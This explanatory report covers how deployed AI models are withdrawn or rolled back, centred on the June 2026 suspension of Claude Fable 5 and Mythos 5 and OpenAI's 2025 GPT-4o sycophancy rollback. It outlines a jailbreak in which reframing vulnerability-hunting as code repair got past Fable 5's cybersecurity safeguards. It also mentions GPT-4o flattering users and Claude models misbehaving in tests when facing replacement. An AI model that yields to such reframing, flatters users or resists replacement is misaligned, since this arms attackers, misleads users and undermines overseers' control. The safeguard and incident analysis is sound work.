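# Rolling back deployed AI models on short notice: the legal and technical requirements

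## What it means to withdraw or roll back a model

Most people use large AI models through an app that sends their requests to a data centre where the model runs, so whoever operates the service can change or remove the model after release. Withdrawing a version means ending access to it, whether or not something replaces it. Rolling back means replacing the current version with an earlier one. Developers have done both at short notice. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after receiving a US government order. Developers cannot withdraw or roll back copies of a model that the public has already downloaded.

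### What a deployed model consists of

The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A copy of the weights works as well as the original, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. To offer the model as a service, an operator has to load the weights onto servers with specialised chips and direct users' requests to them. A model is hosted when the developer or a cloud partner controls the servers and users never receive the weights. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model.

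The operator can change the parts of the system around the weights without any training. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The product layer on top consists of the app, the subscription plans, and the programming interface (API) through which other companies' software sends requests.

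Product names match these layers only loosely. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model. The company released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. If a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user, and an older fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

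One name can also cover successive sets of weights. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on October 7, 2026. By October 29, it had a new version under the same name that gave shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the later version made more factual errors than the earlier one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Plus and Pro subscribers get Luna only as a fallback, after using up their allowance of GPT-6 messages. An instruction to "roll back Luna" would therefore need to include a date, and it would also affect paying customers who never chose Luna.

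Engineers distinguish between snapshots and aliases. A snapshot is a dated version that does not change after release. An alias is a name that the operator can point at a different snapshot without the user changing anything, which makes a rollback quick and nearly invisible. But software that requests a particular snapshot stops working when that snapshot is withdrawn, unless its owner has arranged an alternative.

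### Five acts and a slow contrast

"Pulling" a model can mean at least five things in news reports and company statements, with very different consequences for users.

The mildest form of withdrawal is to restrict a feature while the model stays in service. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response framework for AI developers, lists many such measures. An operator can block particular users, cap the number of prompts per hour, filter the output, cut the model off from the web and other tools, forbid its use in high-stakes applications, or limit access to approved customers. Changing the system prompt is another such measure, and often the quickest. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o after an update that it finished rolling out on Friday, April 25, 2025 made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.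 By Sunday the fault was clear, and late that night, as the company recounts in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect while the faulty weights kept running.

On Monday, OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o to its previous version. This took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. A rollback requires an earlier version that can still run and doesn't have the same defect. O'Brien and colleagues allow for cases in which a developer must also withdraw one or more previous versions because it can't yet tell whether going back would solve the problem.

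Suspension ends access with the intention of restoring it. For example, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on June 12, 2026, under an export-control order whose grounds it disputed. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

At first, users cannot tell a temporary suspension from a permanent withdrawal. Requests fail in both cases, and the operator makes much the same changes to its servers. The two differ in what the operator intends and what it later does with the weights and machines. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta took its science model Galactica offline after three days because it produced false statements. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more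 to withdraw models that are part of many other products. They also treat removal from the market as separate from decommissioning, in which the developer destroys the model's data or hardware, so a model can be permanently off the market while its weights remain intact in storage.

Strictly, a recall concerns products that users already have, as when a carmaker recalls cars it has already sold. The word is now used more broadly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model", although its customers had only ever had access to a service. In EU law, the term still has the narrower meaning, which covers getting a product back, taking it out of service or disabling it once users have it. For downloaded weights, that would mean every holder deleting or disabling every copy.

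The nearest thing to a recall so far is a US Department of Homeland Security order for civilian federal agencies to remove software made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and any application that contains its models. The agencies carry out the order without DeepSeek's involvement. According to TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, the order exempts military and intelligence bodies and does not cover privately owned computers. Agencies have 60 days to request an exception.

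This differs from planned retirement, the routine way a hosted model disappears. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out four stages: active; legacy, when the model receives no more updates; deprecated, when it has a recommended replacement and an end date; and retired, when all requests to it fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On November 23, 2026, it told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on January 22, 2027. Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for newer ones. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again someday.

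A retirement schedule does not guarantee that a model will stay available until its retirement date. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it, and now lists the model for retirement no sooner than June 9, 2027, a year after its release.

### Who controls the running copy

How quickly any of these acts takes effect depends mainly on who controls the running copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o with its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o to its previous state, but it would have had no way to do the same for gpt-oss-120b, even if a serious fault had been found.

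The table below applies this to the places where a model, or something made from it, can exist. Only some of the speeds come from actual cases, and the rest are estimates based on who would have to act.

| Where the copy is | Who can switch it off | Roughly how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | The developer | Hours; about a day for the full rollback at OpenAI |
| Partner cloud, service run by the developer | The developer | Hours, much as on its own servers |
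| Partner cloud, service run by the partner | The partner, at the developer's request or under an order | Hours to days, if the partner cooperates |
| Customer's own hardware | The customer | Days to months |
| Downloaded weights | Each holder, for that holder's copy only | No general switch-off at any speed |
| Fine-tuned version | Whoever hosts it | Hours on the developer's servers; no general switch-off for versions made from downloaded weights |
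| Distilled imitation | Whoever runs the imitation | No switch for the original developer; otherwise as fast as its operator or a court acts |

Partner clouds need two rows because the same cloud company may sell the same model in two ways. Anthropic runs the service on the Claude Platform on AWS. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says it operates the "inference stack", the machines and software that produce the answers. In *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic recommends Bedrock to companies that need their data processed only within Amazon's infrastructure. Those customers therefore use a model that its developer does not operate. This already affects ordinary retirements. Anthropic sets the dates for the platforms it operates, while Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages follow their own schedules.

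Developers have even less access to a model installed on a customer's own systems. Some customers want this separation. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, note that in June 2024 Anthropic described itself as the first AI company to deploy frontier models in classified US government networks. A developer's access to a closed network depends on the contract and the technical set-up. If it has no access, it must ask the customer's staff to withdraw the model.

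After releasing a model's weights for download, a developer can take down its own page and ask the hosting site to do the same. This makes new copies harder to find, but existing copies keep working. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release, from monitoring use and updating safeguards to revoking access and discontinuing the model, and concludes that the host loses all of these controls over downloaded copies. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from their framework, saying its restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

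Whether a developer can withdraw a derivative model (the last two rows) depends on where it runs. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Many developers offer it as a service and keep the result on their own servers, where they can retract it like any other hosted model. A version that someone has fine-tuned from downloaded weights is as hard to retract as the weights themselves. Distillation trains one model on the answers of another, without access to the other's weights. Switching off the original ends the supply of answers, but the distilled model has its own weights and keeps running. This is already a commercial and diplomatic issue. Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, of copying their models.

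How a developer releases a model therefore largely determines whether it can withdraw the model later. DeepSeek, which owes much of its popularity to models that anyone can download, has come to accept this. In late 2026 it announced conditions for withholding its most advanced systems from public download, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models*. If a model matches the world's leaders in a risk area such as cyberattacks, DeepSeek will not offer it for download unless the company's own assessment finds a margin of safety. DeepSeek plans to test such models without the filters that protect its online service, because the models could one day run independently of the company.

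The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes first because it involved most of the tasks of a fast withdrawal and went from order to restored access in under three weeks. The individual tasks follow, starting with having an earlier version ready to run before any emergency. The next topics are the decision to act, the switch itself, partner clouds, dependent customers, and the legal power to compel an unwilling operator. The last are the copies and derivatives that no operator controls, and how to check that a model is really gone and can safely return.

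## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it was already on bad terms with the Trump administration. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The administration then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was contesting the label in court.

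Anthropic and the government had also disagreed over who could use Mythos. Since April, Anthropic had offered an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved a list of 111 organisations and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. It cites a Washington Post report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

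The launch went ahead despite this. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### The warning from Amazon

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic.

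The finding reached the government on Thursday, June 11. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, including those of other companies. It is unclear why Amazon ran the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

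### June 12, hour by hour

The two sides describe the early part of Friday differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official says that officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source says that the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details beyond a "national security threat". Nolan also attributes the 90-minute figure to a source familiar with Anthropic, so it comes only from Anthropic's side. By that account, the deadline was 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the written order.

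The order arrived at 5:21 pm in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic complained that evening that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", but this referred to evidence of the bypass. The order itself was in writing. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter, and Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

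The exact minute when requests began to fail is uncertain. IsDown, which collects outage notices, reproduced Anthropic's status notice as *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The copy is timed 12:50 am on June 13 but gives no time zone. If the time is in UTC, which fits the other accounts, Anthropic posted the notice at 8:50 pm Eastern on June 12. On the same assumption, IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) shows that AWS told its customers at 9:26 pm Eastern that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

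*Grounded*, in the newsletter AI Central, gives the most precise time for the failures, reporting that by 9:59 pm requests to both models returned a "404" error, the standard reply when something cannot be found. It wrongly dates the order to Thursday evening, but Axios also reports that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm. The withdrawal therefore took a little over four and a half hours from the letter, or about nine from the reported phone call.

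Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products needed longer. Notion, which makes workplace software, announced at 11:04 pm Eastern that it had disabled the model, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). At 4:25 the next morning, Netlify, a web-hosting company, posted a notice about failing requests, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

### Why an order about foreigners removed the models for everyone

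Under the letter's terms, Anthropic could keep serving Americans in the United States and apply for a licence to serve anyone else. There was no order to switch anything off, but it was difficult to tell the two groups of users apart.

Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person here means someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The letter therefore covered a French engineer using Fable 5 in Chicago, because of their nationality, as well as an American using it in Paris, because of their location. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have stopped only the American in Paris.

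The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. With penalties for every mistake, the only sure way to comply that evening was to cut off all users. (Lawyers dispute whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all, a question for the section on export control.)

Lutnick may have intended this result. According to a post on the aggregator Backlist promoting a news story on the dispute, AmodeiKnew of the ban on foreign use when he told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the report is accurate, the nationality rule was a way to get the whole model withdrawn, which would fit the administration's earlier request that Anthropic take it down.

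### Who lost access

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but this figure does not show how many of them had used the three-day-old model. Ordinary users lost access only to the newest model, since Opus 4.8 and the rest of the range stayed available. Notion's custom agents, for example, moved to Opus 4.8. According to *The US government switched off Anthropic’s most powerful model*, in the newsletter The AI Corner, Anthropic began refunding people who had paid for Fable 5.

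The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so some people who had helped build the models could no longer use them. Other companies with international teams had the same problem. Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued the government on June 23 after its developers in Canada lost access, according to SC Magazine UK.

The effect on allied governments and their security bodies is harder to establish. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says in general terms that the loss "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities. The claim is plausible, since many of the 111 organisations approved for Mythos access were outside the United States. Nolan quotes a British MP, Al Carns, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Carns was making a political argument about Britain's lost lead in technology, so his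 remark is weak evidence that any hospital depended on the model.

Access for allied bodies remained a problem after the controls ended. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also did not have access to Mythos 5.1, a later model.

### The dispute over the bypass

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. In a post on X, quoted in the newsletter TheZvi, he said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration then reluctantly imposed the export control. He argued that Fable 5 is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, the public gets hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had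 called dangerous. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is a second-hand account from one side.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, testified to a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He acknowledged that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. These reasons are compatible, but in his reported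 answers Kessler did not say what the evaluation found.

Anthropic judged the bypass by how much it added to an attacker's abilities. By its account, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its first statement, on June 12, Anthropic had mentioned only the finding of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

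Anthropic ran those tests on its own product. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, gave an outside assessment of the evidence. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers framed the task as ordinary repair work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts. She considers this routine defensive work, not a bypass. But she read the paper because Anthropic sent it to her and asked for her opinion, and she does not report repeating the experiments.

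In *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) adds in the government's favour that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate flaws. He also reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that other available models could do similar work. Moussouris signed it too, but notes that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore useful evidence about what other models can do, but it can't confirm what Amazon found.

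The accounts of what Fable 5 did are fairly close. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that these centred on "proofs of concept", demonstrations that a flaw can be exploited, which defenders also use (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic's later description matches this. The main disagreement is over what counts as a serious failure. Sacks treated any failure of the guardrails on a Mythos-class model as serious, whereas Anthropic wanted to know whether the failure had exposed anything that only Mythos could do. The published evidence favours Anthropic on that narrower question, because nobody has publicly identified a Mythos-level ability that the technique released. The government may have had evidence that it did not publish.

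Others besides Amazon tested the safeguards. CyberScoop mentions another researcher who claimed a jailbreak within days of the launch. According to TheZvi, Fable 5's model card (the technical document published with it) recorded a substantial jailbreak by the UK's AI Security Institute, which said it was making progress towards a universal one that would work across many harmful tasks. Anthropic said on June 30 that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE (2026) credits a UK team with finding the flaw behind the order, but Anthropic says Amazon found it.

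There is good evidence that Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to do so, and Anthropic has not claimed that it offered to take the model down before the letter came. The evidence that it refused to fix the bypass is weaker. Anthropic's source describes a demand to remove the models and doesn't mention an option to repair them, and the company could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes.

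The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. The White House says it first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic says the company had no earlier sign that officials saw the export of Fable as a threat. Both statements can be true, because the first is about Mythos and the second is about Fable.

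Suspected Chinese access is the least certain part of the story. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on one unnamed person for the claim that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* later gave the suspected access as the reason for the order without these reservations.

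### The talks and the return

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. Fortune (2026) reports that contact continued. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei took a less active part, which reportedly helped to reduce friction.

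On Friday, June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Brown. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named, trusted organisations and their foreign employees, so Anthropic did not have to check each user's nationality. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) explains that the letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees but did not change the requirement for Fable 5. The firm wrongly places this letter one week after the first, but Lutnick refers to "my June 12 letter" and to the progress of "just two weeks" in the text quoted by Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

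The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1, nearly nineteen days after the shutdown. Notion marked its incident as resolved at 6:08 pm Eastern that day. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry had to wait longer, and Anthropic promised to restore the model there "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. SC Magazine UK says that Fable 5 came back after nationality checks were introduced. Anthropic mentioned no such checks in its announcement and said that the model would be available to users globally.

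The main technical change was a new safety classifier, trained to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This is the company's own figure and covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a different jailbreak. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing, but if Anthropic has reported CAISI's view accurately, it is awkward for the government, because Kessler had named CAISI as the department's source of risk assessments.

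The classifier partly supports both sides. Sacks had said the problem should be easy to resolve, and Anthropic found a way to block the technique within weeks. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic concedes that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. After the return, Moussouris still criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders.

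Anthropic also made several commitments to the government, some of which extend work it was already doing. Before releasing a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, with staff on hand during the tests. It will tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It promised joint research teams and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing, without saying how much. It is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports of new jailbreaks around the clock. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed.

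## Keeping an earlier version ready to run

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, was already in service, so nobody had to find, load or test it that evening. A developer that wants to go back to an earlier version of the same model has to have a complete copy of that version, enough hardware to run it, and a recent test showing that it still starts, all arranged in advance.

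### The parts of a restorable version

Engineers save a model as a checkpoint. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint as a set of files with the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that the model reads. The other parts of the version are usually stored elsewhere, and different teams may look after them.

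| Part | What it does | What can go wrong if it doesn't match the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Produce the answers | Users get a different version from the one intended |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered pieces and back | The numbers stand for the wrong text, and the answers are garbled |
| Serving code | Loads the weights and runs them on the chips | The model fails to start, runs slowly or answers differently |
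| System instructions | Guide the model in every conversation | Wording meant to correct the new model's habits distorts the old one's answers |
| Safety classifiers | Block harmful requests and answers | They miss harmful answers or block harmless ones |
| Tool definitions | Tell the model which functions it can call, and how | The model calls a tool that no longer exists |
| Stored user memory | Carries notes about a user between conversations | The old version can't read notes saved in the newer format |

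Tool definitions can change a lot between versions. On September 17, 2026, Google replaced its Antigravity agent, which writes and edits software. The old agent created files with a tool called "write_file", which took two inputs. The new one uses "write_to_file", which takes four, and it edits a file by replacing a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Customers who run these tools on their own machines had to change their software. If Google had gone back to the old agent a month later, the agent would have called tools that those customers had removed.

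System instructions are easier to lose because people often treat them as settings and don't archive them. OpenAI used to store reusable prompts for its business customers. It set November 30, 2026 as the service's end date and told customers to move the text into their own software. Anyone who wants to restore earlier instructions therefore needs their own dated copy.

Restoring only some of the parts produces a version that nobody has tested. If each of the seven parts can be old or new, there are 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, combinations. At best, the developer has thoroughly tested two, the complete old version and the complete new one. Many of the other 126 would probably work, but nobody can tell which during an emergency. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how such combinations can fail. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have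 combined to make the model sycophantic. It also found that user memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Memory remains when the developer restores old weights, so part of a fault could survive the rollback.

The safest approach is to save all seven parts together under one dated label. The label should name a snapshot, because an alias can be moved from one snapshot to another. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, the company moved the alias "chat-latest" to a new snapshot on November 24, 2026 and will keep moving it. An engineer who finds only "chat-latest" in last month's records can't tell from the name which model to restore.

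### Spare capacity

The operator of a popular model runs many identical copies of it, each on its own group of chips. As traffic moves to a new version, the operator reassigns the old version's chips, often to the new one. *Model Rollback Velocity*, a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, describes teams that shrink the old model's share of the hardware once the new one has half the traffic. If they then need to roll back, the only chips available may be the ones running the faulty model.

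Developers can keep the old version ready in three ways. The recovery times below are estimates for a large hosted model.

| Standby | What keeps running | Cost | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully warm | The old version, on enough chips for all traffic | Roughly doubles the hardware bill while it lasts | Minutes, plus the time to redirect traffic |
| Partly warm | The old version, on a fraction of those chips | In proportion to the fraction | Minutes for that fraction of traffic, up to hours for the rest |
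| Weights in storage only | Nothing | Very little | Hours, or days if chips are scarce or the old software no longer runs |

The blog post claims that a prepared team can roll back in fifteen minutes instead of seven hours by spending a few percent more than its normal bill, but it gives no data for these figures. That extra spending could cover a short period of running both versions, though not a permanent duplicate of the whole service. If a developer releases six versions a year and keeps the old version running at full capacity for two days after each release, it runs both versions for 12 days, which adds about 3% to the annual bill. Doing so for a week after each release would add about 12%. Two days would have been too short for GPT-4o, because OpenAI began that rollback three days after the release.

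Some developers also have a partly warm standby because customers still pay for older models. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models, including Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. If it had to withdraw Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 would already be running, but only on enough hardware for the customers still using it.

### How long loading takes

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte (TB). If the service needs 200 copies to handle normal traffic, the machines must load 200 TB in total. If they all read from a shared store that delivers 100 gigabytes per second, loading takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. This doesn't include the time needed to find the chips, start the software or test the result.

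If a fifth of the old capacity, 40 copies, is still warm, it can take 20% of normal traffic immediately. The remaining 160 copies need about 27 minutes to load, so keeping 40 warm shortens loading by less than 7 minutes. The main benefit is that some users, perhaps hospitals or emergency services, have a working model throughout.

The order of loading also affects how many requests go unanswered. If the 160 copies load one after another and each starts serving requests as soon as it is ready, the shortfall shrinks steadily, and the unanswered requests add up to about 11 minutes of normal traffic. If all 160 load in parallel and finish together, the shortfall does not shrink until the end, and the total is about 21 minutes of normal traffic.

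A fifth of the old model's copies, kept warm, may at first handle less than a fifth of the traffic. Operators cache the processed form of text that recurs in many requests, such as long instructions, so that the model doesn't have to process it again. This cache goes stale once users leave a version, and until it fills up again, each copy has more to do per request. Google's prices suggest how much work the cache saves. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a million input tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon at $4.00, or $0.20 if they are already cached.

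Better engineering can cut the loading time. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of methods for running models on shared servers, reports that FlashServe starts models up to 49 times faster than loading them from Amazon's remote storage, but only 3.3 times faster than ServerlessLLM, which keeps the files on each server. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from storing the weights close to the chips. Machines can also pass the weights to one another, so the shared store delivers far fewer than 200 copies.

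Once the weights are stored nearby, other start-up work can take longer than loading them. Kim and colleagues timed how long small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, took to start on servers that had not run them before. The starts took 57 to 85 seconds, and loading the weights took 5–11% of that time. One model with 7 billion parameters took 74 seconds to start, including 7 seconds to load the weights and 24 to compile the model, which means translating it into instructions for the particular chips. Most of the remaining time was spent starting programs and working out how much memory the model would need.

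Kim and colleagues then had one server save the results of this work for others to reuse, and did the general set-up before choosing a model. This cut start times to 11–21 seconds. The compiled files for the 7-billion-parameter model took up 34 megabytes and saved 27 seconds, so a developer should store such files with the weights. A server finds these files using a key calculated from its installed software, which is another reason to preserve the serving code. The percentages probably don't hold for a model with a trillion parameters, because loading time grows with the size of the weights and much of the set-up time does not.

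OpenAI needed about a day to roll back GPT-4o, even though the earlier version had been in full service only days before. The calculated time to load a model is therefore only the minimum for a rollback, and careful operators may take many times longer.

### Retirement schedules and preserved weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers later models that it uses significantly inside the company. TheZvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

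Anthropic's stated reasons for the promise were the wishes of users, the needs of researchers, the possible welfare of the models, and tests in which some Claude models had misbehaved when faced with replacement. Preparing for emergencies was not one of them. The promise covers the weights and some records about each model, but it doesn't mention the serving code, classifiers or tools. On its own, it secures only the cheapest and slowest kind of standby, which may also be incomplete. Anthropic still retires models because the cost of offering them rises roughly in proportion to their number.

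The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026 but kept available to all paying users of its app, and to developers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic declined to promise the same for every model. The case shows that a developer can keep a retired model running, but not how quickly one could be restarted after a year in storage.

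OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview versions may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5, but on October 14, 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027, without stating a reason in its schedule. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which would keep the old version running. The policy does not commit OpenAI to preserving a retired model's weights.

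Google has recently been replacing models much faster. It released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2, 2026, and began sending all requests for the previous version, 3.7 Flash, to the new one on October 8. Developers therefore had 36 days to switch back themselves. According to Releasebot, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10 and scheduled requests for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, to go to Carbon from December 15, a window of 35 days. Once requests are redirected, only Google can restore the earlier version.

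Some older models stay in service but are closed to new users. On September 18, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to protect capacity. Google Cloud, which sells Gemini models to businesses, blocks new access to a version one month before retiring it. A company that has never used the older version may therefore be unable to switch to it in an emergency.

Published shutdown dates are also a poor guide to how long a version will last. Google's *Gemini deprecations* says the dates it lists are the earliest possible. In June 2026 it listed October 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google kept serving the model until December 1.

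### The case against keeping old versions in service

An old version has its own faults, and some of them may be the reason for replacing it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one critic, Terre, thought GPT-4o was especially prone to sycophancy and to reinforcing delusions. He saw the users' campaign to save the model as further evidence of the problem. This is one person's opinion, but it points to a weakness in the 2025 rollback. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced than the faulty update, a low standard that a model could meet and still be sycophantic.

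Outdated safeguards can be more dangerous than outdated weights. An exact copy of Fable 5 as first released would bring back the gap that Amazon found, because it would lack the later classifier. Developers therefore need to apply later security fixes to the versions they keep, but this creates one of the untested combinations described above. A classifier built for one model may miss harmful answers that another model words differently, so the developer has to test the old weights with the new classifier before relying on them.

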